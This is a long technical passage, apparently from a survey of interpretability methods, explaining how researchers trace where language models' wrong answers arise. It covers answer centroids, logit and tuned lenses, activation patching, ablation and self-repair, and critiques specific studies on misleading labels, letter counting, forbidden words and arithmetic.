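Comparing different questions at the same layer avoids common drift, because the hidden states for all the questions contain it. Rana used this comparison in the study of wrong answers described earlier. The study's 2,256 questions come from the free database Wikidata and share 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. One asks "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" (Argentina), and others ask where a town is or which country a film is from. Most facts also appear in one or two other wordings.

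For each layer, Rana calculated the average hidden state, at the last position of the prompt, of all questions to which the model gave the same answer:

c_a = (1/|Q_a|) Σ_(q in Q_a) h_q

Here Q_a is the set of questions that the model answered with a, rightly or wrongly, and c_a is the centroid for that answer. If the model says Ponce was Chilean, the question counts towards the centroid for Chile. The centroids came from questions about half of the people, places and films, and all the tests used the other half.

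Rana next whitened the hidden states to stop outlier dimensions from deciding every distance, keeping the 128 directions in which the states vary most and rescaling them so that all vary equally. For each test question, Rana then found the centroid nearest to its hidden state, among answers of the same kind. Readability is the share of test questions whose nearest centroid belongs to the answer the model gave.

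| Model | Accuracy | Layer of the jump | Depth | Readability one layer before | Readability at the jump | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 15 of 32 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 20 of 28 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 26 of 42 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 10 of 16 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |

In all four models, readability jumps within a single layer, which Rana calls the onset layer. Before the jump, readability is already above chance and above the 11% to 18% achievable from the question's spelling alone, which can provide clues such as a Japanese-sounding name. This early signal may come from general associations with the name.

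Whitening could exaggerate how sudden the change is, so Rana also measured the original states. The distance between centroids, relative to the scatter of questions around them, rose 16- to 25-fold through the network. The two steps into and out of the onset layer accounted for 16% to 32% of that rise on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5% to 13% if the rise had been even across layers. But the rise continued for about ten more layers, so the answer becomes readable suddenly while the questions cluster by answer more gradually. The jump in readability was much smaller for sports (7 to 19 percentage points) than for the other kinds of answer (41 to 52). Sports are the only answers that aren't names, but they also come from a single type of question, so the cause is unclear.

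The centroids represent more than the wording of a question. In Llama-3.1-8B, centroids from one type of question, such as citizenship, identified the answers to other types 91% of the time near the end of the network. Removing the directions that the unembedding matrix uses for the answers' names left readability at 94%. The model could still encode the upcoming output "Argentina" in some other form, and the tests can't distinguish that from a more general representation of the country.

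The most important result for tracing errors is that hidden states cluster by the answer the model gives, even when that answer is wrong. When two models disagreed on a question, each model's state at its onset layer was closer to the centroid for its own answer in 66% to 88% of cases. Centroids built from the true answers identified the true answer in only 61% to 75% of cases, 6 to 13 points above each model's accuracy. So if a model wrongly answers "Chile" when the correct answer is "Argentina", its hidden state at the onset layer usually clusters with those of other questions it answers with "Chile". There may be no earlier layer at which the state was closer to the Argentina centroid.

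### Moving a state to another answer

To test whether the model uses these positions, Rana took 121 to 233 wrong answers per model and changed the hidden state at one layer:

h_new = h + (c_right − c_given)

If the model had answered "Chile" instead of "Argentina", this adds the difference between the two countries' centroids. These moves corrected 83% to 97% of the wrong answers late in the network (at 90% depth), but at most 1% before the onset. Random moves of the same length as the late ones changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases but produced the right answer in only 2% to 4%. Moves towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases, so the effect isn't specific to right answers.

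Moves in the early layers are smaller because the centroids are closer together there, so Rana also compared moves of similar size. Just before the onset, moves of 5% to 8% of the state's length corrected 0% to 1% of errors. At the first depth tested at or after the onset, moves of 6% to 8% corrected 4% to 16%. The contrast was clearer in a further test in Llama-3.2-1B, where a move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of errors at the onset layer but at most 2% before it. Even a 44% move before the onset corrected no more than 4%, the same as a random move.

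So size alone doesn't explain why early moves fail. Rana suggests, without testing it, that the answer reaches the last position only at the onset and overwrites whatever was there. The Dallas experiments described earlier fit this explanation, since the hidden state at the city's name mattered in earlier layers than the hidden state at the last position did. If Rana is right, a wrong answer reaches the last position at the onset layer, but the mistake may have happened at an earlier word.

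### Near misses

A wrong answer to an open question is a near miss if the model picks the right option when given the same question as multiple choice. Rana required the right choice in at least three of four orderings of the options. Near misses made up 60% of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 54% in Qwen2.5-7B and 52% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B. Independent random guesses would meet this threshold about 5% of the time, so many of the smallest model's near misses may be luck.

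At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the hidden state in near misses, and fourth to eighth nearest in other errors. This rank separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. The right answer's rank in the model's final output did about as well (0.77 to 0.82), and the model's confidence in its reply did worse (0.49 to 0.66). Both ranks therefore show when the right answer was a close competitor, but neither can be used to warn users of a mistake, because calculating them requires knowing the right answer.

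The method also needs many questions that share an answer. Rana built a centroid only when a model had given the same answer to at least five training questions about three or more subjects. To trace the question about Australia's capital this way, a researcher would first need to collect other questions that the model answers with "Canberra" and others that it answers with "Sydney". Sentences or pieces of reasoning would rarely recur as answers often enough to have a centroid.

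## Naming the layer where the wrong answer takes over, and testing whether it is the cause

A lens gives a value for every layer, but a claim about where an answer went wrong usually names just one. Choosing that layer takes a rule, and different rules can give very different results for the same trace. Suppose an eight-layer model answers "Sydney" and a lens gives these margins, where a positive number means that Canberra is ahead:

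+0.1, −0.2, +0.3, +0.9, +0.4, −0.5, −0.6, −2.0

| Rule | Layer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing: the wrong answer leads for the first time | 2 | The margin is −0.2 |
| Last sign change: the wrong answer takes a lead it never loses | 6 | The margin goes from +0.4 to −0.5 and stays negative |
| Held threshold: the first of three layers in a row below −0.3 | 6 | The margins are −0.5, −0.6 and −2.0 |
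| Steepest drop | 8 | The margin falls by 1.4, compared with 0.9 at layer 6 |
| Half the final gap: the margin first reaches half its final value | 8 | Half of −2.0 is −1.0 |

The crossover layer is the layer where the margin last changes sign. The first crossing is the least reliable of these choices, because lenses work worst in the early layers, where a small lead may reflect only how common each word is. The last sign change ignores such brief leads, but it treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 2. If the margin at layer 5 were −0.01 instead of +0.4, the crossover layer would move from 6 to 5, while the threshold rule would still pick layer 6. But the threshold rule needs two arbitrary numbers. If we required four layers in a row instead of three, it would find no layer in this trace, and a three-layer rule always misses an answer that changes in the last two layers.

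The steepest drop and half the final gap depend on the size of the margin, which normalisation can distort.

None of the rules identifies a cause. If we ignore normalisation, undoing layer 6's drop would leave a final margin of −1.1 and undoing layer 8's would leave −0.6, so the model would still answer "Sydney" in both cases.

Some studies choose a layer by comparing runs. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examines questions where rewording the question without changing its meaning flips the model's answer. Its "first divergence layer" is the earliest layer at which the logit lens's top token differs between the two wordings. This rule needs no list of possible answers, but it can pick up irrelevant differences. If the question asks for a city and the top token at layer 3 is "the" for one wording and "a" for the other, the runs count as diverging there, even though neither token is a city.

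Other studies compare groups of questions. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) traces words such as "ambulance" and "911" through the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, for 65 hazards that the model recognised and 79 that it missed. It picks the layer where the words' ranks differ most between the two groups, relative to their spread. Because that layer is chosen by comparing groups, it may not be where the model missed any particular hazard. The largest of 28 differences is also likely to be partly due to chance, so it is safer to choose the layer using half of the cases and test it on the other half.

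### Prediction depth

Belrose and colleagues used prediction depth, which can be computed without knowing the right answer. A prompt's prediction depth is the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing. In the trace above, it is 6 if we compare only the two cities. It could be larger across the whole vocabulary, since a word such as "the" might still rank first at layer 7.

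They tested whether prediction depth reflects how hard a question is, using 143 versions of Pythia 12B saved during training. For each question, they found the training step after which the model's top answer no longer changed, and compared it with the prediction depth in the finished model. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 multiple-choice tasks, from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two tasks and lower than the tuned lens's on eight.

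Questions that the model settled late in training therefore tend to be settled in later layers too. The model can also settle on wrong answers. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the correlation was 0.50 although the model answered only 21% correctly. If "Sydney" takes over in an unusually late layer, the question may be hard for the model. The tuned lens can also underestimate the depth, because it sometimes shows an outcome too early.

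### The hard decision layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied a steepest-change rule to multiple-choice questions. They gave four open models 100 questions from each of four datasets, with options labelled A to D. At every layer, they ranked the four letters with the logit lens and averaged the rank of the letter that the model finally chose. If r_l is this average at layer l, the hard decision layer is the one with the largest drop:

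r_(l−1) − r_l

This formula follows the paper's definition in words. The paper's printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which would pick the largest rise instead. The table shows the share of right answers in the readout for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at the last layer |
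|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

Qwen's accuracy jumps from chance to its final level almost at once. The other models make smaller jumps and keep improving afterwards, and Mistral is already well above chance before its jump. It is a little uncertain how sharp these jumps are, because the paper describes the same before-and-after figures for Qwen and Llama as averages over many layers in one place and as values at single layers in another.

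The hard decision layer was the same on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral, and moved by one layer for Granite. For Llama, it moved from 18 to 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Accuracy there rose from 29% to 41%, then fell to 32% at the last layer. Later layers seem to have turned some right answers into wrong ones, but with only 100 questions, the nine-point drop could be chance. A fine-tuned version of the same model did not have this drop.

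An average can also hide differences between individual questions. If 60 questions settle at layer 18 and 40 at layer 26, the rule gives layer 18 for all of them. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions, the letter that Llama finally chose had an average rank of 1.97 at the hard decision layer, so another letter must still have been ahead on many questions. The averages also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether mistakes settle at the same depth as correct answers.

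Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that the models essentially select their answers at this layer. The data fit equally well with the explanation that a model may pick an option earlier and convert it into a letter only at this layer. The lens tracks only the letters, so it would then show chance accuracy in the earlier layers. The layer would also be the same on every dataset because the format is the same. The paper lists untracked forms of the answer, such as "second", among its limitations.

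Changing the labels gives mixed evidence. When the options had Roman numerals, the layer stayed the same, but Qwen's accuracy after that layer was 57%, compared with 70% for letters on the same questions. The last layers then raised that accuracy from 57% to 77%. So at least some of what the late layers do depends on how the prompt labels the options. On mathematics problems without options, Qwen's top token settled at around the same layer, but less distinctly.

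### Copying a state from a run that goes right

All these rules describe a readout. To test whether a hidden state affects the answer, researchers copy it into another run, a technique called activation patching. Tracing a mistake this way takes two prompts, a plain one that the model answers correctly and a misled one that it answers wrongly. The misled prompt might be "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales. The capital of Australia is". The method has three steps:

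1. Run the plain prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run the misled prompt and record the final margin.
3. Run the misled prompt again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one. Let the later layers run normally and record the new margin.

Researchers repeat the third step for other layers and positions. They usually report the result as a normalised logit difference:

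score = (patched margin − misled margin) / (plain margin − misled margin)

Suppose the margin is +3 for the plain prompt, −2 for the misled one and +2 after patching. The score is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8, so the patch restored 80% of the difference. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means full recovery.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to accuracy and probability. A patch that moves the margin from −2 to −0.1 scores 0.38, but accuracy would not change because the answer is still wrong. Probability can exaggerate or hide an effect, since adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on its starting probability.

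The score can still mislead. If a patch damages the model so badly that both cities get the same logit, the margin becomes 0 and the score is 0.4, although the model is no better at identifying the capital. Checking whether Canberra's own probability rises would expose this problem. Barez and colleagues warn that the score also becomes unstable when the two original margins are close together. For example, if they are +0.2 and −0.1, a patch that raises the margin by 0.6 gets a score of 2.

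The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of measure. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, five layers at a time. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's input vectors, patching worked best around layer 16. This peak almost disappeared when they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. As they varied the number of layers patched at once, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced subjects. They suspect that the noise gives the model inputs unlike any it normally receives, and recommend replacing words instead.

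To trace a mistake, a researcher should therefore make the two prompts as alike as possible. This is hard if the model gets the question wrong however it is worded, because there is no correct run to copy from. The researcher can then copy a state from a related question, or move the state towards the average for the right answer as Rana did, but both methods change more than the error.

### Late patches and missing partners

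A patch at a late layer succeeds almost automatically, because the output at the last position depends only on the final hidden state there. Copying that state from the plain run reproduces the plain answer exactly. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched component in a late layer already contains results from every earlier layer of the correct run. Suppose the score at the last position is 0 up to layer 15 and 0.9 from layer 18. The information that decides the answer has reached that position by layer 18, but earlier layers may have computed it at another word.

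Researchers can narrow this down by replacing only what one attention or MLP block adds. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words that their instructions forbid, compares replacing the whole hidden state with replacing only the attention output. It does this at each layer, at the position where the forbidden word would appear. It also includes a check on the code, in which a run that replaces nothing must give exactly the original probability.

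A patch at the last layer is also a useful check, because we know it should succeed. The same reasoning casts doubt on a negative result in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026). Marín wrote 300 questions, appended either a right or a wrong one-token answer to each, and ran models on both texts. In the wrong-answer runs of LLaMA-2 13B, the right token's share of the probability split between the two answers fell as low as 8% under the logit lens. Copying in states from the right-answer runs did not produce consistent recovery in any band of layers, in that model or in Mistral 7B. Marín considers this consistent with either a process spread over many layers or a local one that the patches missed.

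But the two texts differ only in their last token, and earlier positions cannot attend to it. Copying the full hidden state at that token should therefore turn one run into the other, giving a score of 1 at every layer. Copying a state from an earlier position should do nothing, because the states there are identical. A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, recovered uniformly across layers, and Marín excluded it as an artefact. Its scores were above 1, which suggests a fault, but a working patch should also produce uniform recovery. The negative result is therefore weak evidence that the process has no single location.

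A patch can also fail because the cause has several parts. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" only if one component picks out the country and another picks out the word "capital", and the misled prompt disrupts both. Restoring only one of them would not correct the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also patching in the opposite direction, by copying states from the misled run into the plain one. Disrupting either component would then break the right answer, so this test finds both. If either component were enough by itself, restoring one would correct the answer, but disrupting one would have no effect.

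*In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B with example questions that had misleading labels. Patching the most effective single layer closed only 6.7% of the gap between the misled and normal runs, but patching the top five layers together closed 89.2%. If the five effects were independent, they would add up to at most 33.5%, so the layers must depend on one another. (These patches presumably replaced only what each layer adds, since replacing the full hidden state at a late layer would have closed most of the gap alone.) The most effective layer, 14, is also in the range where the lens showed the right answer being lost, so both methods point to the same general area.

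### Ablation and random directions

Ablation doesn't need a matching second prompt. Researchers remove a component's output and see whether the answer changes. They can replace the output with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated prompt. Zero is often a poor choice because the component's output may never be close to zero in normal use.

*Fragile Reasoning* counts a component as contributing to a mistake if setting its output to zero produces the right answer. This criterion is too generous on its own, because when only two answers are plausible, almost any disruption can sometimes switch the model from one to the other. Barez and colleagues recommend removing random components of the same size for comparison, and checking whether removing the original component also affects unrelated behaviour. If removing a layer corrects "Sydney" but also makes the model fail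 on Japan and France, the removal has probably damaged the model's recall of capitals in general.

Experiments that push a hidden state along a chosen direction need a similar control, a push of equal length in a random direction, like the random moves in Rana's study.

The comparison can also show that a promising direction has no more effect than a random one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a probe at layer 21 to recognise written reasoning in which an error carries through to later steps. Pushing hidden states along the probe's direction, at strengths from −10 to +10, did not change the error rate, and neither did pushing them along a random direction. A wider test over several layers, with 5,400 generated replies, also found no effect. Most of those replies came from one type of case with an error rate of 0%, so they could show that the pushes didn't cause errors, but not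 whether they could prevent them. The paper concludes that such perturbations can't shift this behaviour. It seems safer to conclude only that these particular pushes didn't, because the model could use the same information in another direction or combine it with something the pushes left unchanged.

### Causes that the lens can't see

A layer can cause an error without affecting the readout at that depth. Suppose layer 3 in the eight-layer example adds a feature for "largest city" in a direction that the output step does not use. The margin then drops at layers 6 and 8 because those layers read this feature. The lens shows nothing unusual at layer 3 and a crossover at layer 6. But preventing layer 3 from adding the feature would undo both drops and correct the answer, changing the final margin from −2.0 to +0.3. Undoing only one of the two drops would leave the answer wrong.

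McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the difference between a layer's direct and total effects in a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. Direct logit attribution estimates the direct effect. The total effect also includes the changes a layer causes in later layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones. In the last layers, nearly all of the effect was direct, since few layers came after them.

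### Later layers can make up for an ablation

McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a middle layer often had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution suggested. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top token, also lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the score lost from ablating middle layers.

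Compensation like this could hide the source of a mistake. Suppose the final margin is −1 and one layer contributes 1.4 to Sydney's lead. Without compensation, removing that layer would raise the margin to +0.4, and the model would answer "Canberra". If later layers offset 70% of the change, the margin rises by only 0.42, to −0.58, and the model still answers "Sydney". Someone who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the layer didn't contribute to the mistake. The change in the margin would show that it did, which is another reason to report the margin.

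Compensation is also unpredictable. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. One cause is the final normalisation, whose divisor changes when a head's output is removed.

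More recent work suggests that much of this response is not a reaction to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to their normal value (a dose λ of +1), to the midpoint between the true and false statements (0), or to the value for the opposite statement (−1). They then measured how much each later component supported the verdict:

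E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a component's support that doesn't depend on those neurons, and γ is how strongly the component responds to them. If own is −0.2 and γ is −0.8, the component contributes −1.0 in the normal run, −0.2 at the midpoint and +0.6 when the signal is reversed. An ablation that moves the neurons to the midpoint raises the component's contribution by 0.8. The component was already opposing the neurons before the ablation and now opposes them less, so the increase only looks like a repair.

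Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two new doses fairly well. The share of opposing components may be lower in the whole network, because the researchers selected components whose output favours or suppresses words such as "true" and "false". They also used only statements that the models judged correctly, so it is unknown whether wrong answers show the same pattern.

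If it does hold for wrong answers, a single ablation is hard to interpret, because setting a component to zero or to its average can correspond to a different dose on each prompt. Partial patches would give a clearer picture:

h_new = h_misled + k (h_plain − h_misled)

A researcher would raise k from 0 to 1 in steps and record the margin each time. If the margin moves steadily towards "Canberra", and random changes of the same length have no such effect, this is good evidence that the difference between the two states affects the answer.

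## Ordinary mistakes: misleading examples, arithmetic, counting and facts

When a model makes a mistake, researchers sometimes conclude that it had computed the right answer but failed to output it. The best evidence for this would be a trace in which the right answer ranks first in the middle layers and later falls behind. In many mistakes, though, the right answer never ranks first, or the model finds an intermediate fact but doesn't get from it to the answer. The choice of examples also matters, because some patterns appear in almost any collection of wrong answers.

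### False labels in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, described the best-known case of an answer that gets worse in later layers. They showed models up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new item to classify. In the misleading prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way. In a toy version of the task, every vegetable might be labelled "sport". They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, including film reviews and news topics.

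With 40 examples in the prompt, the open model GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate when the examples' labels were false than when they were true. Under the logit lens, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers and then diverged. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the layer where this accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, it fell between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, it fell between layers 13 and 17.

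Accuracy with false labels declined after the critical layer. GPT-J's answers at layer 16 were more accurate than the full model's on all but one dataset, and Llama-2-7B's answers at layer 19 were more accurate than its final ones on all 14.

These gains don't by themselves show that the middle layers had the right answer. On a task with two labels, a readout with no information would score 50%, while a model that had perfectly learned the swapped labels would score 0%. Stopping early could therefore raise accuracy just by avoiding the wrong answer. In a test on film reviews, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The early readouts beat chance with the real words but not with the letters. So at least on that dataset, the middle layers connected the reviews with the ordinary meaning of the labels.

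Even so, "the model knew" is too strong as a general description. GPT-J averaged 65.5% accuracy when the examples had true labels and 37.4% when they had false ones. Removing every layer after 16 raised accuracy with false labels to 47.7%, which recovers just over a third of the loss. It is also debatable whether the final answers are mistakes. If 40 examples label every vegetable "sport", labelling a beet "sport" is a sensible continuation of the text.

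### The heads that copy false labels

Most of the damage in GPT-J came from attention in the late layers. Removing only the attention blocks after layer 16 raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost the same accuracy as removing those layers entirely, while removing only the MLP blocks gave 38.0%. Removing late layers helped much less in the larger GPT-NeoX, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 46.1%, a gain smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points.

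Halawi and colleagues then searched for individual heads that look up the labels of similar earlier examples. They scored each head by

score = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

Suppose there are three labels and the new item is a vegetable. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the labels of earlier vegetables and 20% to all other labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. The researchers use the term "false induction heads" for high-scoring heads that promote the labels they attend to. In GPT-J, the top five raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's, compared with an average difference of −0.04 for random sets of five heads.

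Setting the output of these five heads to zero reduced the accuracy gap by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were true. Removing five random heads barely helped. This is fairly strong causal evidence, because the researchers chose the heads using only the toy task and tested them on other data. But most of the gap remained, and when only half the labels were false, removing the same heads reduced the gap by just 15% on average.

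Belrose and colleagues also found the decline with depth when they used the tuned lens on three BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, so it isn't specific to the logit lens. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in the somewhat newer Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on eight classification tasks. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the much stronger models of 2026.

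### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about letter counting in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They conclude that models "frequently compute the correct answer internally" and that late layers then suppress it. They used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the correct answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters did about as well as guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models' answers were spread almost evenly.

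Linear probes did far better, recovering the count at the last token of the word with over 80% accuracy at most layers, on words outside their training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, but still well above guessing. Datta and colleagues report that the right count was readable even when the model answered wrongly.

However, each letter had its own probe, so the probe for "p" predicts only the number of p's. It could succeed if the hidden state records the word's spelling, even if the model hasn't counted anything. To check, a researcher could keep the word the same and ask the model about a different letter. If the "p" probe did equally well, it would be reading the word's spelling instead of an answer to the question.

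The evidence for suppression has a different problem. Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers and followed the gap

gap = P(answer given) − P(right answer)

This gap must be positive at the last layer, because they selected cases in which the model gave the wrong answer. If both tokens have almost no probability in the early layers, the gap must grow in some later layer. It can grow without the right answer's probability falling. Suppose the probability of "1" rises from 5% to 40% and that of "2", the right answer, rises from 4% to 10%. The gap grows from 1 point to 30, although the right answer's probability has more than doubled.

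The last layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 points in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. A simple explanation is that late layers add a default answer. If so, the same layers would help Qwen answer correctly for words where the right count is 1. Tracing those cases would show whether the late layers react to the right answer or just favour "1".

When Datta and colleagues copied states between prompts, they found no single attention layer that reliably carried the letter information to the answer position, only small effects spread over many layers. This gives some support to a weaker conclusion, that the model may have the spelling at the word's position but fail to turn it into a count at the answer position. They did not test a repair.

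### Words the model is told not to say

Instructions such as "do not use the word Paris" show why a lead before the last layer needs careful interpretation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts, each with an instruction forbidding its one natural answer. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of replies when the model's probability of giving it without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

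In this second group, failures and successes diverged in the last layers. Without the instruction, the forbidden word ended with a probability of 94% in the prompts that later failed and 93% in those that later succeeded. With the instruction, it ended at 86% in failures and 22% in successes. Under the logit lens, the word had almost no probability up to layer 21 (of 28, numbered from 0). Its probability then rose in both cases, but in successes it peaked around layer 25 and fell, while in failures it kept rising.

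Here the late layers help by making a word that should not appear less likely. Stopping the model at layer 25 would probably turn some successes into failures. The final layer's MLP block added 12.4 logits to the forbidden word in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Both contributed to the difference between failures and successes, but the MLP block contributed more.

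The study also shows why researchers need to trace successes as well as failures. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it did the same in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't by itself explain the failures. The first version of the paper had sorted failures into types without measuring how often each sign appeared in successes. One sign was more common in failures: adding the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

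The paper's patching results are harder to interpret. Copying late hidden states from runs without the instruction into runs with it raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes, but lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures. The paper concludes that late layers carry the instruction's effect in opposite directions in the two groups. But the 250 patched prompts came in equal numbers from five probability bands, while 438 of the 624 failures in the full set came from the highest band. In that band, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average even in failures, so undoing the instruction's effect at the last layer should raise the probability. The average drop in patched failures therefore seems to come from the lower bands, where failures are much less common.

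### Comparing 9.8 with 9.11

Some models answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was always wrong when the prompt used a question-and-answer format and always right when it used a simpler one.

Under the logit lens, the two runs looked similar until layer 25 of 32. At that layer, the token "9" had a probability of 22.2% in the successful format and 0.3% in the failing one, where the top token was "both", at 36.5%. (A figure in the same paper gives 58.5% instead of 22.2%.) Sandoval treats "9" as the first token of the right answer, but the wrong answer, "9.11", also begins with "9", so this token can't distinguish between them. The trace shows that the model was closer to starting its reply with a number in the successful format. To trace how the model compares the two numbers, a researcher would need to examine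 the layers after it had written "9.", when the next token could be "8" or "11".

To test whether layer 25 causes the failure or is only the first layer where it becomes visible, Sandoval copied parts of the successful run into the failing one. Copying full hidden states at layers 20 to 30 produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output at layer 10 corrected the answer every time, but copying it at layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying in the opposite direction made the successful format fail. If these results hold, the decisive difference arises about 15 layers before the lens shows it.

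The gibberish may simply come from misaligned tokens. The two prompts have different lengths, but the code matched their tokens by position, so it could have pasted the state for one word onto a different word. Sandoval instead concludes that the formats use incompatible representations.

The repair at layer 10 needs independent replication. Any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads reportedly fixed the answer, seven never did, and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked. Nothing in the model's design makes even-numbered heads different from odd ones, so a pattern this exact could well come from a fault in the code. The paper reports 1,000 successful trials, but the trials were run at temperature 0, which normally gives the same reply every time, so repeating one question a thousand times adds almost no evidence.

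The paper also reports that the repair worked for 80% of the five pairs of numbers tested, but its table shows the mistake in only two pairs and a successful repair in one. The paper is therefore at best a detailed account of one question in one model.

### Arithmetic

Simple arithmetic allows a larger test because researchers can generate thousands of problems with known answers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.2-3B to read the correct result. They based the probes on the assumption that the model stores a number as a set of waves with different periods, a little like the hands of a clock. They then counted how often at least one layer's probe found the correct result.

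| Operation | Model's accuracy | Model wrong, but some probe right | Model right, but no probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% | 0.03% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% | 5.9% |

The division figures may overstate how often the model computed the right result but failed to output it. Researchers trained these probes on the true results, so the probes may have learned to do part of the calculation. Counting a success at any layer also gives the method many chances to be right by luck. A fairer test would choose one layer in advance and compare the probe with one given only the two input numbers.

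For multiplication, the wave-based probes missed the result in about a quarter of the cases where the model answered correctly. They also failed to find the correct result in most cases where the model answered wrongly, so this is weak evidence that the result was absent. General-purpose lenses can miss more. For long numbers split into several tokens, the probes could recover the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy in Llama 1B, while the tuned lens reached only about 50%.

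Štefánik and colleagues also found that at some layers, the result the probe read moved further from the correct one. Removing such layers improved accuracy on multiplication or division in four of six cases. This fits the idea that some layers spoil a good intermediate result, though six cases are few. Pushing hidden states towards the correct number fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The researchers had to supply the correct number, so this repair shows that the model can use the inserted information, but not that it already had it.

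Other arithmetic traces show little sign that the correct answer leads early. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) used probes on Qwen3-4B to read the correct digit and the digit the model would give. Both became readable abruptly at layer 24. If the model is usually right, though, the two digits are usually the same, so they would become readable together regardless of what happens in the errors. The probes would have to be scored on wrong answers alone to show whether the correct digit appears first and is then replaced. In one set of errors on ten-digit sums, 657 out of 705 were off by exactly one, as they would be if the model mishandled a carry. A mishandled carry is a failed step in the calculation, so the model may never have formed the full correct answer.

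*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for the true result and the model's output on three-digit additions, and combined them to predict mistakes. Both are useful because a probe for the true result alone can't show what the model was about to output.

*Benford's Curse* (2025) applied the logit lens to basic arithmetic and traced a preference for certain digits to the later layers. Part of this analysis used only problems on which several digits were about equally likely at a middle layer, so any preference in that sample had to appear later. The analysis still shows which digits the late layers favour when earlier layers don't clearly favour one.

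### When the intermediate answer wins

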